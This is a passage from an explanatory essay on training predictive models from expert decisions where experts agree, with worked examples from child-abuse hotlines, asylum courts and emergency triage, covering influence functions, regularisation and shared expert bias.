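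The rates do, however, limit how often two experts can agree. If they say yes at rates a and b on comparable cases, the share of cases on which they agree must be between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. That range is 0 to 1 when both rates are 0.5, and 0.90 to 1 when both are 0.95. This is a good argument for De-Arteaga and colleagues' choice of extreme probabilities, since rates near 0 or 1 almost determine the agreement, while rates near 0.5 barely limit it.

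If both experts have a rate of 0.95 and decide independently, they agree about 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05², the same calculation used for chance agreement in kappa). The table shows how the figures change with the cut-off.

| Share of yes decisions | Least possible agreement between two experts | Agreement if two experts decide independently | Chance that ten independent experts all agree |
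|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80% | 82% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 90.5% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 98% | 90% |

For a case at the edge of the high-agreement set, a second worker would have had roughly a one in ten chance of deciding differently, and a team of ten would often include a dissenter. Expected agreement is higher for cases further inside the set. A stricter cut-off gives more agreement but fewer cases, and it requires more accurate calibration. Among 1,000 cases with a probability of 0.99, a calibrated model should be wrong on about ten, so an agency needs many records to tell 0.99 from 0.98.

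Calibration also guarantees only that predictions are right on average. Suppose the model gives 1,000 reports a 0.96 probability of being screened in. Every worker would screen in 900 of them. In the other 100, the caller sounded unsure, which no database records, and only 60 per cent of workers would screen in each report. That makes 960 screened in, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Two randomly chosen workers would agree on about 95 per cent of reports overall, but on only 52 per cent of the 100 doubtful ones. The method would put all 1,000 in the high-agreement set, because the recorded facts can't separate the doubtful reports from the others.

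In this example the overall agreement of 95 per cent is higher than the 92 per cent that independence would give at a rate of 0.96. Auerbach and Sobel prove that unrecorded evidence that experts share raises agreement above the independence figure under two conditions. The experts must decide independently given everything they both see. They must also read the unrecorded evidence in the same direction, so that whatever makes one judge more likely to grant asylum doesn't make another less likely to. The second condition is plausible for strong evidence of persecution, but it could fail at a hotline, where news that a grandmother has moved in might reassure one call worker and worry another. Agreement could then fall below the independence figure.

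To say how far above that figure agreement might be, Auerbach and Sobel have to assume how strongly the unrecorded evidence makes judges' decisions move together, compared with the recorded facts. For example, suppose the recorded facts give each of two judges a 0.3 chance of granting asylum in half of the cases and a 0.7 chance in the other half. If the unrecorded evidence has no effect, the judges agree 58 per cent of the time. If it makes their decisions move together as much as the recorded facts do, they agree 66 per cent of the time. The records can't show which is closer to the truth, so Auerbach and Sobel vary the assumed strength of the unrecorded evidence.

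### Could another expert have had the case?

Widely different rates are much better evidence that experts disagree than similar rates are that they agree. Auerbach and Sobel describe an earlier study, *Refugee Roulette*, of 23 judges in Los Angeles who had each heard at least 50 cases with Chinese applicants. The judges' grant rates ranged from 9 to 81 per cent. If the judges with the lowest and highest rates had comparable cases, they would agree on at most 28 per cent of them, whatever one assumes about unrecorded evidence.

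But the cases may not have been comparable, even though the courts assign judges at random. Some judges are more likely than others to get certain kinds of case, such as those involving minors. Some judges also served in different years, so they could not have heard the same applications. Auerbach and Sobel also object to using the most extreme pair of judges as evidence about a typical pair.

They therefore compared each judge only with colleagues who could have received the same case, meaning those scheduled to be in court on the date of the first hearing. They found such a colleague for 92,218 of the 102,388 applications in the 16 busiest courts and dropped the rest. They also left out people who applied for asylum only after the government had begun removal proceedings, because these people usually knew who their judge was and might have decided whether to apply on that basis. In the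 remaining cases, they found limited disparity between judges and "substantial potential agreement".

The size of that agreement depends on their assumptions, but the restriction to eligible colleagues is useful whether or not we accept the result. A hotline could apply the same restriction using its shift records. If only one worker was on duty on certain nights, the data don't show what anyone else would have done with those calls, unless they resemble calls that came in at other times. It seems sensible to check this before looking for agreement.

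### Giving one expert slightly more weight

Even when several experts are eligible for a kind of case, one of them may have handled most of those cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues check for this by measuring expert influence, which is how much a prediction changes when one expert's past decisions get slightly more weight in training. If the model's confidence about a case depends mainly on one expert's decisions, that expert's influence should be larger than the others'.

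For small changes, calculus gives each expert's influence without the need to retrain the model once per expert. Let θ be the model's parameters and L(θ) its training loss, which is larger the worse the model fits the recorded decisions. Let L_h(θ) be the part of the loss from expert h's cases. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize L, where its slope, ∇L(θ̂), is zero.

1. Give each of expert h's cases a weight of 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, and leave every other case at 1. The loss becomes L(θ) + εL_h(θ), and its minimum moves to new parameters θ_ε.
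2. The slope must be zero at the new minimum too, so ∇L(θ_ε) + ε∇L_h(θ_ε) = 0.
3. For a small enough change, ∇L(θ_ε) is approximately H(θ_ε − θ̂). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Rearranging gives θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L_h(θ̂).
4. The change in the prediction p(x) for a case x is the change in the parameters multiplied by how sensitive the prediction is to each of them. Dividing by ε gives the expert's influence on that case:

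I_h(x) = −∇p(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_h(θ̂)

The inverse Hessian converts a small change in the loss into the resulting change in the parameters. Where the loss curves sharply because many cases constrain a parameter, the same change in the loss moves that parameter less. The Hessian is the same for every expert, so the program has to compute it only once.

The formula becomes much simpler for a group of cases that has one parameter to itself in a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no answers. The influence of expert h on the prediction for that group is then

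I_h = (h's share of the group's cases) × (h's own yes rate − the model's prediction)

A worker who took 20 per cent of the calls in the group and screened them all in would have an influence of 0.2 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.008 on a prediction of 0.96. Giving that worker's decisions 1 per cent more weight would raise the prediction by 0.00008. The size of this influence matters only relative to the other workers' influences.

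### Three measures and a rule

For each case the calculation produces one influence per expert, and De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise these with three measures.

The first is how spread out the influence is. One way to compute this is to rank the experts from most to least influential, ignoring whether they raise or lower the prediction, and take the average rank, weighted by influence. An average of 1 means a single expert has all the influence. With six experts, the highest possible average is 3.5, which is reached when all have equal influence.

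The second is the share of the influence that points the same way. To calculate it, we can separately total the influences that raise the prediction and those that lower it, ignoring signs, then divide the larger total by the sum of both. The result ranges from 50 per cent, when the experts' influences in the two directions are equal, to 100 per cent, when they all point the same way.

The third question is whether the influences are all negligible, with none exceeding some tiny cut-off. Ratios between such small numbers are mostly noise, and if giving any single expert more weight doesn't change the prediction, the prediction doesn't seem to depend on any one expert.

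A case enters the high-agreement set if its predicted probability is extreme and its influence is either all negligible or both widely spread and mostly in one direction. Here is how the rule would apply to four cases with extreme predictions and six workers. The agency in this example requires an average rank of at least 2.5 and at least 80 per cent of the influence in one direction, and sets the cut-off for negligible influence at 0.002. Influences are shown in thousandths.

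| Influences of six workers | Average rank | Largest share in one direction | In the high-agreement set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 100% | Yes |
| 30, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 100% | No, one worker dominates |
| 8, 7, −7, −6, 5, −5 | 3.2 | 53% | No, workers pull in opposite directions |
| All between −1 and 1 | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, influence is negligible |

Changing the cut-offs has different effects. Raising the required spread or the required share in one direction can only remove cases. Raising the cut-off for negligible influence can only add them, because more cases then skip the other two measures. That cut-off also has to suit the size of the staff. If 500 workers shared a group of cases equally, even a worker who dismissed every report in a group with a prediction of 0.96 would have an influence of only −0.0019. A cut-off of 0.002 would let every case in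 the group through, and the second step would do nothing. (This matters less than it might seem, since with equal shares the first step is already fairly safe.)

### The penalty that makes the second measure work

If developers train the model only by minimising the loss, no case can pass the second measure, however well the experts agree. This is because the influences of all the experts on any case add up to exactly zero. Giving every expert 1 per cent more weight multiplies the whole loss by 1.01, which doesn't move its minimum, so the upward and downward influences must cancel. The share in one direction is therefore always 50 per cent.

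De-Arteaga and colleagues use L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the parameters. Developers normally use it to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in the data. It pulls many predictions away from 0 and 1 and sets some parameters to exactly zero. With this penalty, the influences no longer have to cancel, because giving every expert more weight makes the penalty relatively weaker and lets confident predictions become more confident.

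Suppose four workers each took 100 of the 400 calls in a group with its own parameter, and screened in 100, 99, 99 and 98 of them. Without a penalty, the model predicts 0.99. The first worker's influence is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025, the last worker's is −0.0025, and the other two have none. The four workers are nearly unanimous, but with a cut-off of 0.002 the rule would exclude the group because the positive and negative influences are equal in size. If a penalty pulls the prediction down to 0.97, the influences become 0.0075, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.0025. All four are positive and no worker dominates, so the method can detect the agreement.

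Whether experts appear to agree therefore depends partly on how strongly the developer penalises the parameters. Developers choose the penalty to improve predictions on new cases, and the value that does this best need not be the best for detecting agreement. Anyone using the method should vary the penalty as well as the three cut-offs and check whether the same cases stay in the set.

### An expert who alone handles a subgroup

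The penalty also matters for the kind of case the method was supposed to catch. Suppose the only Spanish-speaking call worker takes every Spanish-language call and screens in 99 per cent of them, and that these calls have their own parameter.

Without a penalty, the model predicts 0.99. Giving this worker extra weight increases the weight of every decision that determines the parameter in the same proportion, so the best fit is still 0.99. By the simple formula, the worker's influence is 1 × (0.99 − 0.99) = 0. Every colleague's influence is also zero, since none of them took these calls. The third measure therefore indicates agreement about a kind of case that only one person has ever decided.

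This is a serious problem because zero influence can mean two opposite things. Many experts may decide alike, so that the prediction would hold without any one of them, or a single expert may determine the prediction so completely that giving that expert more weight doesn't change it.

A penalty helps, but it helps less the more calls the one worker has taken, because it has less effect on a parameter when more cases determine it. Suppose the penalty lowers the prediction for 400 such calls from 0.99 to 0.97. The worker's influence is now 0.02, all of the influence belongs to one person, and the first measure correctly keeps the calls out of the high-agreement set. With 8,000 calls, the same penalty lowers the prediction only to 0.989. The worker's influence is then 0.001, which is below the cut-off of 0.002, so the calls enter the set and the worker's habit is counted as agreement.

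Very small subgroups can cause a different error. If the worker took only a few calls in Spanish, L1 regularisation may set the parameter for Spanish calls to zero, and the model then treats them like any other calls. Its predictions for them come from decisions that the rest of the staff made about other families. Influence on those predictions could be spread across the staff and point the same way, in which case the method would infer agreement about Spanish calls from agreement about English ones. The staff might in fact agree about Spanish calls, but the records contain no evidence that they do.

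De-Arteaga and colleagues tested a less extreme arrangement. In one of their simulations, a single expert saw 95 per cent of the women. The remaining 5 per cent makes a large difference. Suppose a model has a separate parameter for a group of 1,000 women, and the main expert sees 950 of them and says yes to all. Ten colleagues see five each of the remaining women and say yes to one in five. The overall yes rate is 0.96, so without a penalty the model predicts 0.96 for everyone in the group. These cases therefore pass the first step, although the colleagues would have said no to most of them.

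The second step detects the problem. The main expert's influence is 0.95 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.038. Each colleague's is 0.005 × (0.20 − 0.96) = −0.0038, or −0.038 for all ten. The influence is far from negligible and splits evenly between the two directions, so the rule excludes the women from the set. If the colleagues had seen fewer than about one woman in 400, the main expert's influence would have fallen below 0.002 and the rule would have included the women. A simulation with 95 per cent concentration therefore reasonably tests the method where experts overlap a little, but it can't show that the method works where they don't overlap at all.

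### A small change in weight and a removed expert

The derivation describes what happens when ε is close to zero, but removing an expert means setting ε to −1. A small influence therefore doesn't establish that the model would predict much the same thing without that expert.

In the example of the 1,000 women, the main expert's influence of 0.038 suggests that removing him would lower the prediction from 0.96 to about 0.92. The prediction would actually fall to 0.20, because only his colleagues' decisions would remain. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) attributes such errors to a term that the influence calculation leaves out, which grows with the square of the group's share of the training data. That square is one in a million for one record in a thousand, but close to 1 for an expert who handled most of the data.

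On real data the approximation often does better than this. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared the predicted and actual effects of removing many kinds of groups from real datasets. The two correlated surprisingly well, even where the predicted sizes were badly wrong. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that this correlation arises in certain settings but need not hold in others. A good correlation would be enough to rank experts by importance, which is mainly what the first measure needs. It is less reassuring for the third measure, which compares the size of each influence with a fixed cut-off.

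Neural networks add further problems. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that estimates for groups were fairly accurate for small networks but poor for large and complex ones. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on the same data can produce different networks, because the starting values and the order of the data are partly random. If a prediction changes after an expert gets more weight, some of the change may be due to chance. Logistic regression avoids this problem because its loss normally has a single minimum, and it is also quick to fit.

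For a simple model, then, it would be worth also using the slower method of refitting the model without each expert in turn. With a few dozen call workers, this means a few dozen extra fits. It would also reveal the model's reliance on the lone Spanish speaker. Without that worker's calls, only the penalty would determine their parameter, and it would set the parameter to zero. If the prediction depended on that parameter alone, it would drop from 0.99 to 0.5. This check could still miss the problem if the rest of the model produced a confident prediction, so a developer should also count how many experts decided cases of each kind.

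### Cases the model can't predict

The method is designed to find agreement, and it provides very little information about the cases it leaves out. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a model's failure to predict a decision does not show that experts disagree about it.

One reason is that experts often know things that aren't in the model's data. Suppose every call worker screens in a certain kind of report when the caller sounds frightened and screens it out otherwise, and half of the callers sound frightened. The workers agree on every report. But the database doesn't record the caller's tone, so a calibrated model gives each report a 0.5 probability of being screened in. The records would look the same if the workers were tossing coins. Auerbach and Sobel give the equivalent example of two judges who each have a grant rate of 50 per cent and always agree.

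A model can also fail because it is too simple. For example, workers might all screen in a report when a child is very young or when there have been several earlier calls, unless a relative already lives in the home. A logistic regression that only adds up separate effects may fit this rule badly and give middling probabilities to reports that no worker would find difficult. A more flexible model could move these reports into the high-agreement set even though the experts' decisions haven't changed.

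The cases outside the set are therefore a mixture of real disagreement, shared knowledge that the records lack, and poor modelling. Leaving them out is cautious if the aim is to avoid learning from one person's habits. But it also discards some of the decisions that may be most valuable, those where the experts all respond to something the records don't contain.

A small amount of double review could test the inference directly. An agency could draw 100 cases from the high-agreement set and ask a second worker to decide each one without seeing the first decision. If 90 of the decisions matched, the true rate of agreement would probably be between 83 and 94 per cent. The second worker would need the same information as the first, including any recording of the call. Otherwise, some of the disagreement would only reflect missing information. It would make sense to draw extra cases from the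 kinds of report that one worker mostly handled, where the method is weakest, and some from outside the set to see how much agreement the method has missed.

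## Does it help to learn from experts only where they agree?

The reason for learning from experts only inside the high-agreement set is that disagreement limits their accuracy. When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is right. So if they agree on 60 per cent of cases, their average accuracy can be at most 80 per cent (the 60, plus half of the remaining 40). If they agree on 98 per cent, it can be as high as 99 per cent.

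But higher agreement also lowers the experts' minimum possible accuracy. If two experts agree on 60 per cent of cases, their average accuracy must be at least 20 per cent, because one of them is right in every dispute. If they agree on 98 per cent, it could be as low as 1 per cent. So high agreement makes it possible for their decisions to be excellent labels, but doesn't show that they are. Whether a model should learn from those decisions also depends on how good the outcomes are for the same cases.

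### Five patients, two records

De-Arteaga and colleagues call their way of combining the two records label amalgamation. If A is the high-agreement set, the new label Ỹ for a case with recorded facts x is

Ỹ = D if x is in A, and Ỹ = Y otherwise

Suppose a hospital wants a model to help nurses decide which emergency patients to treat first. The expert decision D is whether the nurse marked the patient as urgent, and the observed outcome Y is whether the hospital later admitted the patient. The construct of interest, C, is whether the patient needed urgent care. Of five invented patients, the first three are in the high-agreement set because the decision model gives them extreme probabilities and no single nurse dominates the predictions.

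| Patient | Predicted chance that a nurse says urgent | Decision D | Admission Y | Amalgamated label | One-sided label | Real need C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe allergic reaction, sent home after treatment | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sprained wrist, admitted for lack of help at home | 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heart attack with only nausea and a sore jaw | 0.04 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
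| Dizziness caused by a stroke | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Back pain that eased with rest | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nurses' decisions are wrong for three of the five patients, and the admissions are wrong for two. The amalgamated label is wrong only for the patient with the heart attack. Nurses nearly always send such patients to the waiting room, so the method replaces a correct outcome with their shared mistake.

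Each label inside the set is the decision the nurse made, even if most colleagues would have decided differently. If nurses mark 97 of 100 similar patients as urgent, 97 of the labels are 1 and three are 0, and a model trained on them should predict about 0.97 for such patients.

### Trusting agreement in one direction

A developer might have good reason to trust experts when they agree that a case is serious, but not when they agree that it isn't. The one-sided version of label amalgamation uses expert decisions from only one end of the high-agreement set. In the table, it uses the nurses' decisions only where they agree that a patient is urgent, and admissions for everyone else. It also mislabels one patient, but a different one. It labels the heart attack correctly but the sprained wrist as urgent.

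This version suits an outcome with many missed serious cases but few false alarms. Foster care may be such an outcome, because judges seldom remove a child who is in no danger, but many children in danger stay at home. A developer who believes this would let experts change a 0 to a 1, but not a 1 to a 0.

At a child-abuse hotline, the choice of version also affects which reports the model can learn from. If call workers consistently dismiss some kind of report, the two-sided version labels those reports 0, although nobody investigated them. This adds many more training cases, but their labels depend entirely on the workers' judgement. The one-sided version leaves those reports out because it has no label for them. If the developer trains only on investigated reports, D is 1 for all of them, so the two versions can differ only on the rare report that was investigated even though workers nearly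 always dismiss its kind.

### Choosing between two models at prediction time

The hybrid model leaves the labels alone. The developer trains a decision model and an outcome model separately. When a new patient arrives, the program checks whether the patient's recorded facts fall in the high-agreement set. If they do, it gives the decision model's prediction, and otherwise the outcome model's. (The check doesn't need a decision about the new patient, since both the predicted probability and the experts' influence on it can be computed from the recorded facts and the old decisions.)

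With unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit any pattern, the hybrid and amalgamated models would both predict P(D = 1 | x) inside the set and P(Y = 1 | x) outside it. They differ in practice because real models are less flexible and have limited data.

Suppose low blood pressure is common in severe allergic reactions. Changing the labels of patients with these reactions from 0 to 1 makes a logistic regression put more weight on low blood pressure, which raises its predictions for every patient who has it, including patients on whom the nurses disagree. This could help if the nurses have noticed a danger that also applies to those other patients. It could also let the nurses' judgement influence predictions in cases where the method was supposed to rely on outcomes. The hybrid avoids this, but its scores jump at the edge of the set. A patient with a decision-model probability of 0.951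 gets a score of 0.951, while a nearly identical patient at 0.949 might get the outcome model's score of 0.10.

The jump points to a problem with both methods: they put two different probabilities on one scale. Call workers nearly always visit some families with a history of substance abuse, whose children nearly always stay at home. If these families are in the high-agreement set, they score above 0.95. Families outside the set are scored by their probability of placement, and even among referrals with Allegheny's top score, only about 55 per cent ended in placement. The families who are nearly always visited therefore rank above families whose children are more likely than not to enter foster care.

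That order might be acceptable for deciding whether to send someone to the home, since both families would get a visit, but it is a poor one for deciding whom to visit first. The hybrid at least makes it easy to show staff which model a score came from, so they don't compare the two kinds of score directly.

### When does amalgamation reduce label error?

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that amalgamation reduces label error, or at least doesn't increase it, if decisions inside the high-agreement set match the construct at least as often as outcomes do. The reasoning is short. Outside the set, the label is the outcome before and after, so the errors there don't change. The whole difference comes from inside:

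P(Ỹ ≠ C) = P(Y ≠ C) − P(A) × [P(Y ≠ C | A) − P(D ≠ C | A)]

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are in the set. Admissions are wrong for 60 of the 300 and for 105 of the other 700, so there are 165 errors in all. If the nurses are wrong about only 30 of the 300, amalgamation reduces the total to 135.

The premise here is an average over the whole set, which isn't enough to support De-Arteaga and colleagues' conclusion, because they state it for given features, meaning for patients with particular recorded facts. Suppose 250 of the 300 patients have common complaints, and the nurses are wrong about 10 of them while admissions are wrong about 55. The other 50 are elderly patients with infections, and the nurses are wrong about 20 of them while admissions are wrong about 5. The totals are still 30 and 60, so the premise holds. But for the elderly patients, amalgamation raises the share of wrong labels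 from 10 to 40 per cent. The premise would have to hold for each kind of patient separately to guarantee an improvement for all of them.

The theorem is also about labels, and a model trained on labels with fewer errors can still be worse. This is a particular risk inside the high-agreement set, because the decisions there are almost all the same. Suppose nurses mark 1,000 patients as urgent but only 600 need urgent care, so 400 decisions are wrong. Suppose admissions are wrong 450 times, with errors purely at random, because the hospital admits 55 per cent of the patients who need urgent care and 45 per cent of those who don't. If the recorded facts distinguish the two groups, a model trained on plenty of admissions data can learn which group has the higher admission rate and rank every patient correctly. A model trained on the nurses' decisions would have 1,000 identical labels and learn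 no ranking, so its AUC would be 0.5 even though its labels have fewer errors.

### A good decision can be a bad label

The premise is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because experts often act on risks well below 50 per cent. Suppose call workers screen in all 100 reports of a certain kind, each about one child. Of these children, 30 are at risk, and five of those 30 later enter foster care. As a label for risk, placement in foster care is wrong for 25 children, while the decision to screen in is wrong for 70.

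The call workers may still have been right every time. If a visit does little harm compared with leaving a child in danger, a 30 per cent risk is a good reason to visit. The decisions are bad labels here because the workers were judging whether a report deserved a visit, which is different from the chosen construct. If that judgement were the construct, the decisions would be good labels and the premise might easily hold.

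More generally, suppose that experts say yes to every case in a group, a share r of the cases is truly positive, and the outcome correctly identifies a share p of all the cases as positive, with no false alarms. The decisions are then right in a share r of the cases and the outcomes in a share 1 − r + p, so the decisions are at least as accurate only if r is at least (1 + p) / 2. When 5 per cent of the children enter foster care, the decisions are the better label only if more than 52.5 per cent of the group is truly at risk.

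So a developer has to define the construct precisely before asking whether experts or outcomes match it better. The developer can't answer that question from the records, but a small review could help. It needs to cover only the cases in the set where D and Y differ, because in all the others they are right or wrong together. Where they differ, exactly one of them is right, so the premise holds if the decision is right in at least half of those cases.

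A panel could examine 100 such cases in depth, using everything learned since the original decisions. If the panel sided with the original expert in 65 of them, the share across all such cases would probably be between 55 and 74 per cent, which would support using the decisions. The panel would have to be less prone to the experts' mistakes than the experts were, or it would repeat them. It would also be sensible to look at the main kinds of case separately, because an average can hide differences between them.

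### A simulated emergency department

Researchers can check a method against the construct if they simulate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues took real vital signs from emergency-department patients and simulated which patients needed care and what 20 experts decided about them. Because they knew every patient's true need, they could compute an AUC for the need itself, which no hospital could do from its own records.

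When the simulated experts were imperfect, the outcome model had an AUC of 0.796 and the amalgamated model about 0.86, according to the 2022 preprint. This means that out of 100 pairs of patients, each with one in need and one not, the outcome model ranked about 20 in the wrong order and the amalgamated model about 14. The decision model's AUC was between 0.43 and 0.55, about as good as guessing and sometimes worse.

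Mixing in expert decisions can help even when a model trained on those decisions does no better than a coin flip. An invented example with 500 patients shows how.

| Patients | Number | Nurses say urgent | Hospital admits | Urgent need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe allergic reactions | 80 | 100% | 10% | Yes |
| Strokes with vague symptoms | 120 | 30% | 80% | Yes |
| Minor complaints | 300 | 50% | 20% | No |

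A decision model ranks the allergic reactions first, the minor complaints second and the strokes last. Only 80 of the 200 patients in need rank above the minor complaints, so the AUC is 0.40. An outcome model ranks the strokes first, the minor complaints second and the allergic reactions last, so its AUC is 0.60. Amalgamation uses the nurses' decisions for the allergic reactions, where the nurses agree, and admissions for the rest. The allergic reactions then score 1.0, the strokes 0.8 and the minor complaints 0.2. Every patient in need ranks above every patient with a minor complaint, so the AUC is 1.

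A decision model's overall AUC is therefore a bad test of whether its experts are worth learning from. Experts can be excellent on one kind of case and poor on all others, and a method that identifies the cases they judge well can use what they know. The simulation is good evidence that De-Arteaga and colleagues' method can do this when experts are reliable where they agree.

The simulation can't show how often real experts are reliable where they agree, because the researchers decided what the simulated experts knew. (They also ran a harder test, with simulated experts who share a bias.) Before relying on the figure of 0.86, a hospital would have to check that its nurses resemble the simulated ones, which requires some measure of true need.

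De-Arteaga and colleagues cite two other ways to deal with imperfect labels, Snorkel and rank pruning, in the version that *Management Science* published in 2025 but not in the preprint. Snorkel combines several noisy sources of labels by estimating how reliable each source is, much as Dawid and Skene did for doctors. It needs more sources than the one decision and one outcome available for each case.

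Rank pruning removes training cases whose labels conflict most with a model's own confident predictions. It works well when the wrong labels are scattered at random among the yes cases and among the no cases. The wrong labels caused by a construct gap usually aren't random in this way. If the hospital almost never admits patients with allergic reactions, a model trained on admissions will confidently predict no admission for them. Pruning would then keep the wrong labels and remove the few patients the hospital did admit. Expert decisions are useful here because they add information from outside the outcome records.

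### Testing the blend on Allegheny's calls

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried the method on real data from 46,544 calls to Allegheny County's hotline between 2010 and 2014, before the county had a screening tool that could affect the decisions. The training outcome was foster placement within 730 days.

No record showed which children had truly been at risk, so the researchers compared models on three later events: foster placement itself, the family receiving services, and the agency substantiating the claim, meaning that it investigated and concluded that the allegation was supported. For each event, they measured precision as the share of the highest-scored 25 per cent of calls that were followed by that event.

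For example, if a model's highest-scored quarter contains 250 calls and 75 of them led to placement, its precision for placement is 30 per cent. The top quarter contains the same number of calls for every model, so a model with higher precision also finds more of the placements. This measure is more practical than AUC for an agency that can investigate only a limited number of families, because it ignores how well the model ranks the calls below the top quarter.

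Using three events makes sense because each captures a different part of the construct. A model trained on placement should predict placement well, but it may rank a family low if the children are likely to stay at home with support. If a blended model finds more of those families without losing many of the placements, it has probably learned something about risk that the placement label doesn't capture. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that their approach narrowed the construct gap and predicted better than learning from either outcomes or decisions alone. They chart the precision results without stating the values, so it is hard to judge how large the gain would be for a hotline.

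The comparison covers only calls that the county investigated. When a call worker screened out a report, there was no caseworker to arrange services or substantiate the claim. Suppose the county investigated 200 of a model's 250 top-scored calls, and 60 of those led to placement. The precision among investigated calls is 30 per cent. If the county had also investigated the other 50, the precision for all 250 would have been between 24 per cent (if none of the 50 led to placement) and 44 per cent (if all did).

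This gap in the data probably doesn't affect all models equally. An outcome model could be most valuable for the dangerous calls that workers tend to dismiss, but those calls have no recorded result. An amalgamated model gives high scores to calls that workers nearly always investigate, so almost all of its top choices from the high-agreement set can be checked. The experiment can therefore show which model better ranks the families that workers chose to visit, but not which would find more of the families they missed.

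The other weakness is that services and substantiation are themselves human judgements. A caseworker decides whether the evidence supports an allegation, and staff decide what help to offer. They work for the same agency as the call workers and may have had similar training. If both groups tended to mistake poverty for neglect, call workers would screen in poor families and caseworkers would substantiate the claims. A model trained on the call workers' decisions would then predict substantiation very well, and its precision would rise, even though it had learned nothing about danger to children.

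The results fit the opposite explanation equally well. Call workers and caseworkers may agree because both recognise real risk, in which case we would want the model to predict substantiation better. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a record that depends less on the agency's opinion. Hospital visits for injuries would be a reasonable choice, since the developers of the county's tool have already linked their placement scores to such records. These records would miss most neglect, but if a blended model also ranked injured children higher, that would be much better evidence that the agreement reflects real risk.

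Hotline workers may sometimes agree because they are following a rule rather than using their judgement. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that Allegheny investigates all calls alleging physical or sexual abuse, and that other allegations, such as unsafe or unsanitary living conditions, are harder to gauge. If a developer's records include calls that the county must investigate, the decision model will predict those investigations with near certainty. No worker's influence will stand out, so the calls will enter the high-agreement set. Amalgamation would then label nearly every child in these calls as at risk.

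The rule may be a very good one, but it was never meant to identify which of those children are in danger. A developer should remove calls decided under the rule before looking for agreement, and label those calls by their outcomes instead. Workers had a real choice on the remaining calls, so their agreement there can at least reflect what they know.

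## What happens when experts agree on a mistake?

When nurses nearly always send a certain kind of patient to the waiting room, label amalgamation uses that decision as a label, whether it is right, as for a sprained wrist, or wrong, as for a heart attack. The method infers that a decision is correct because experts agree on it, which is often reasonable but can fail badly.

### Why agreement is usually a good sign

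Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, yes and no are equally common, and the doctors' errors are independent. They are both right in 64 per cent of cases and both wrong in 4 per cent. When they agree, they are therefore right 64 times out of 68, or 94 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the doctors know something relevant, make their mistakes independently, and are answering the question the model is meant to answer.

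Common training can break the assumption that each expert is right more often than wrong. If every nurse learned to recognise heart attacks from descriptions of typical male patients, each of them might be right about only 30 per cent of women with unusual symptoms. Even if their errors were independent, two nurses who agreed about such a patient would be right 16 per cent of the time (0.09 / 0.58), so their agreement would be evidence against their answer.

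When experts share a rule of thumb or a stereotype, such as the belief that women exaggerate pain, their errors are no longer independent. Suppose two doctors follow the same rule in half of their cases and judge the other half independently. Both the rule and their own judgement are right 80 per cent of the time. When the two doctors agree, they are right 86 per cent of the time. When ten such doctors all agree, they are right only 82 per cent of the time, because ten doctors judging independently would rarely all agree, so when they do, it is usually because they followed the rule.

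An exclusionary policy breaks the assumption about goals. If a clinic tells its staff never to give priority to uninsured patients, they will unanimously deny them priority, even if they know which ones are seriously ill. Their decisions correctly reflect what the policy allows, but are very poor labels for medical need.

Decision records alone can't reveal any of these failures. Two hospitals could each deny priority to all 100 women with the same recorded facts, even if two of the women needed it at one hospital and 40 at the other. The decisions would be identical, so the decision model's probabilities and each nurse's influence would be too. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that they can't test whether agreement means correctness. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) call this "an unverifiable assumption" in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*.

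### Simulated experts who screen out women

Researchers can simulate experts who share a mistake and see whether the model copies it. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this in their simulated emergency department by making experts deny priority to women. The table shows how the method should respond to each version of the bias, assuming for simplicity that the experts make no other mistakes.

| Bias | Chance that a woman who needs priority gets it | What should keep the bias out of the labels |
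|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts screen out all women | 0.50 | The decision is hard to predict |
| All experts screen out 80% of women who need priority | 0.20 | The decision is hard to predict |
| One biased expert sees 95% of women | 0.05 | One expert dominates the influence |
| All experts screen out all women | 0 | Nothing |

The results fit this explanation. In the first three versions, the amalgamated model had an AUC between 0.801 and 0.816, slightly better than the outcome model's 0.795. In the last version, its AUC fell to 0.602. A decision model can predict with near certainty there that no woman will get priority, and no single expert stands out, so the experts' refusals become the labels.

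The method therefore works better against a partial bias than against a total one. Even in the versions where it still helped, it lost most of its advantage. The amalgamated model had reached about 0.86 without the shared bias.

The third version's result also depends on the settings. When De-Arteaga and colleagues loosened the influence threshold, the single expert's bias entered the labels and the AUC fell to 0.596, about as low as when every expert was biased.

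A weaker bias can also put wrong labels into the high-agreement set when few patients need priority. Suppose that 20 of 100 women with the same recorded facts need priority, and experts screen out 80 per cent of those 20. Only four of the 100 get priority, so the decision model predicts 0.04. That is below the 0.05 cut-off, so the women enter the high-agreement set with 16 wrong labels. Fair experts would have given priority to all 20, and the method would have used outcomes instead of the experts' decisions. The simulation's main description also applies the 80 per cent only to women who need priority, but its appendix applies it to all women. The difference matters little if experts would have screened out the other women anyway.

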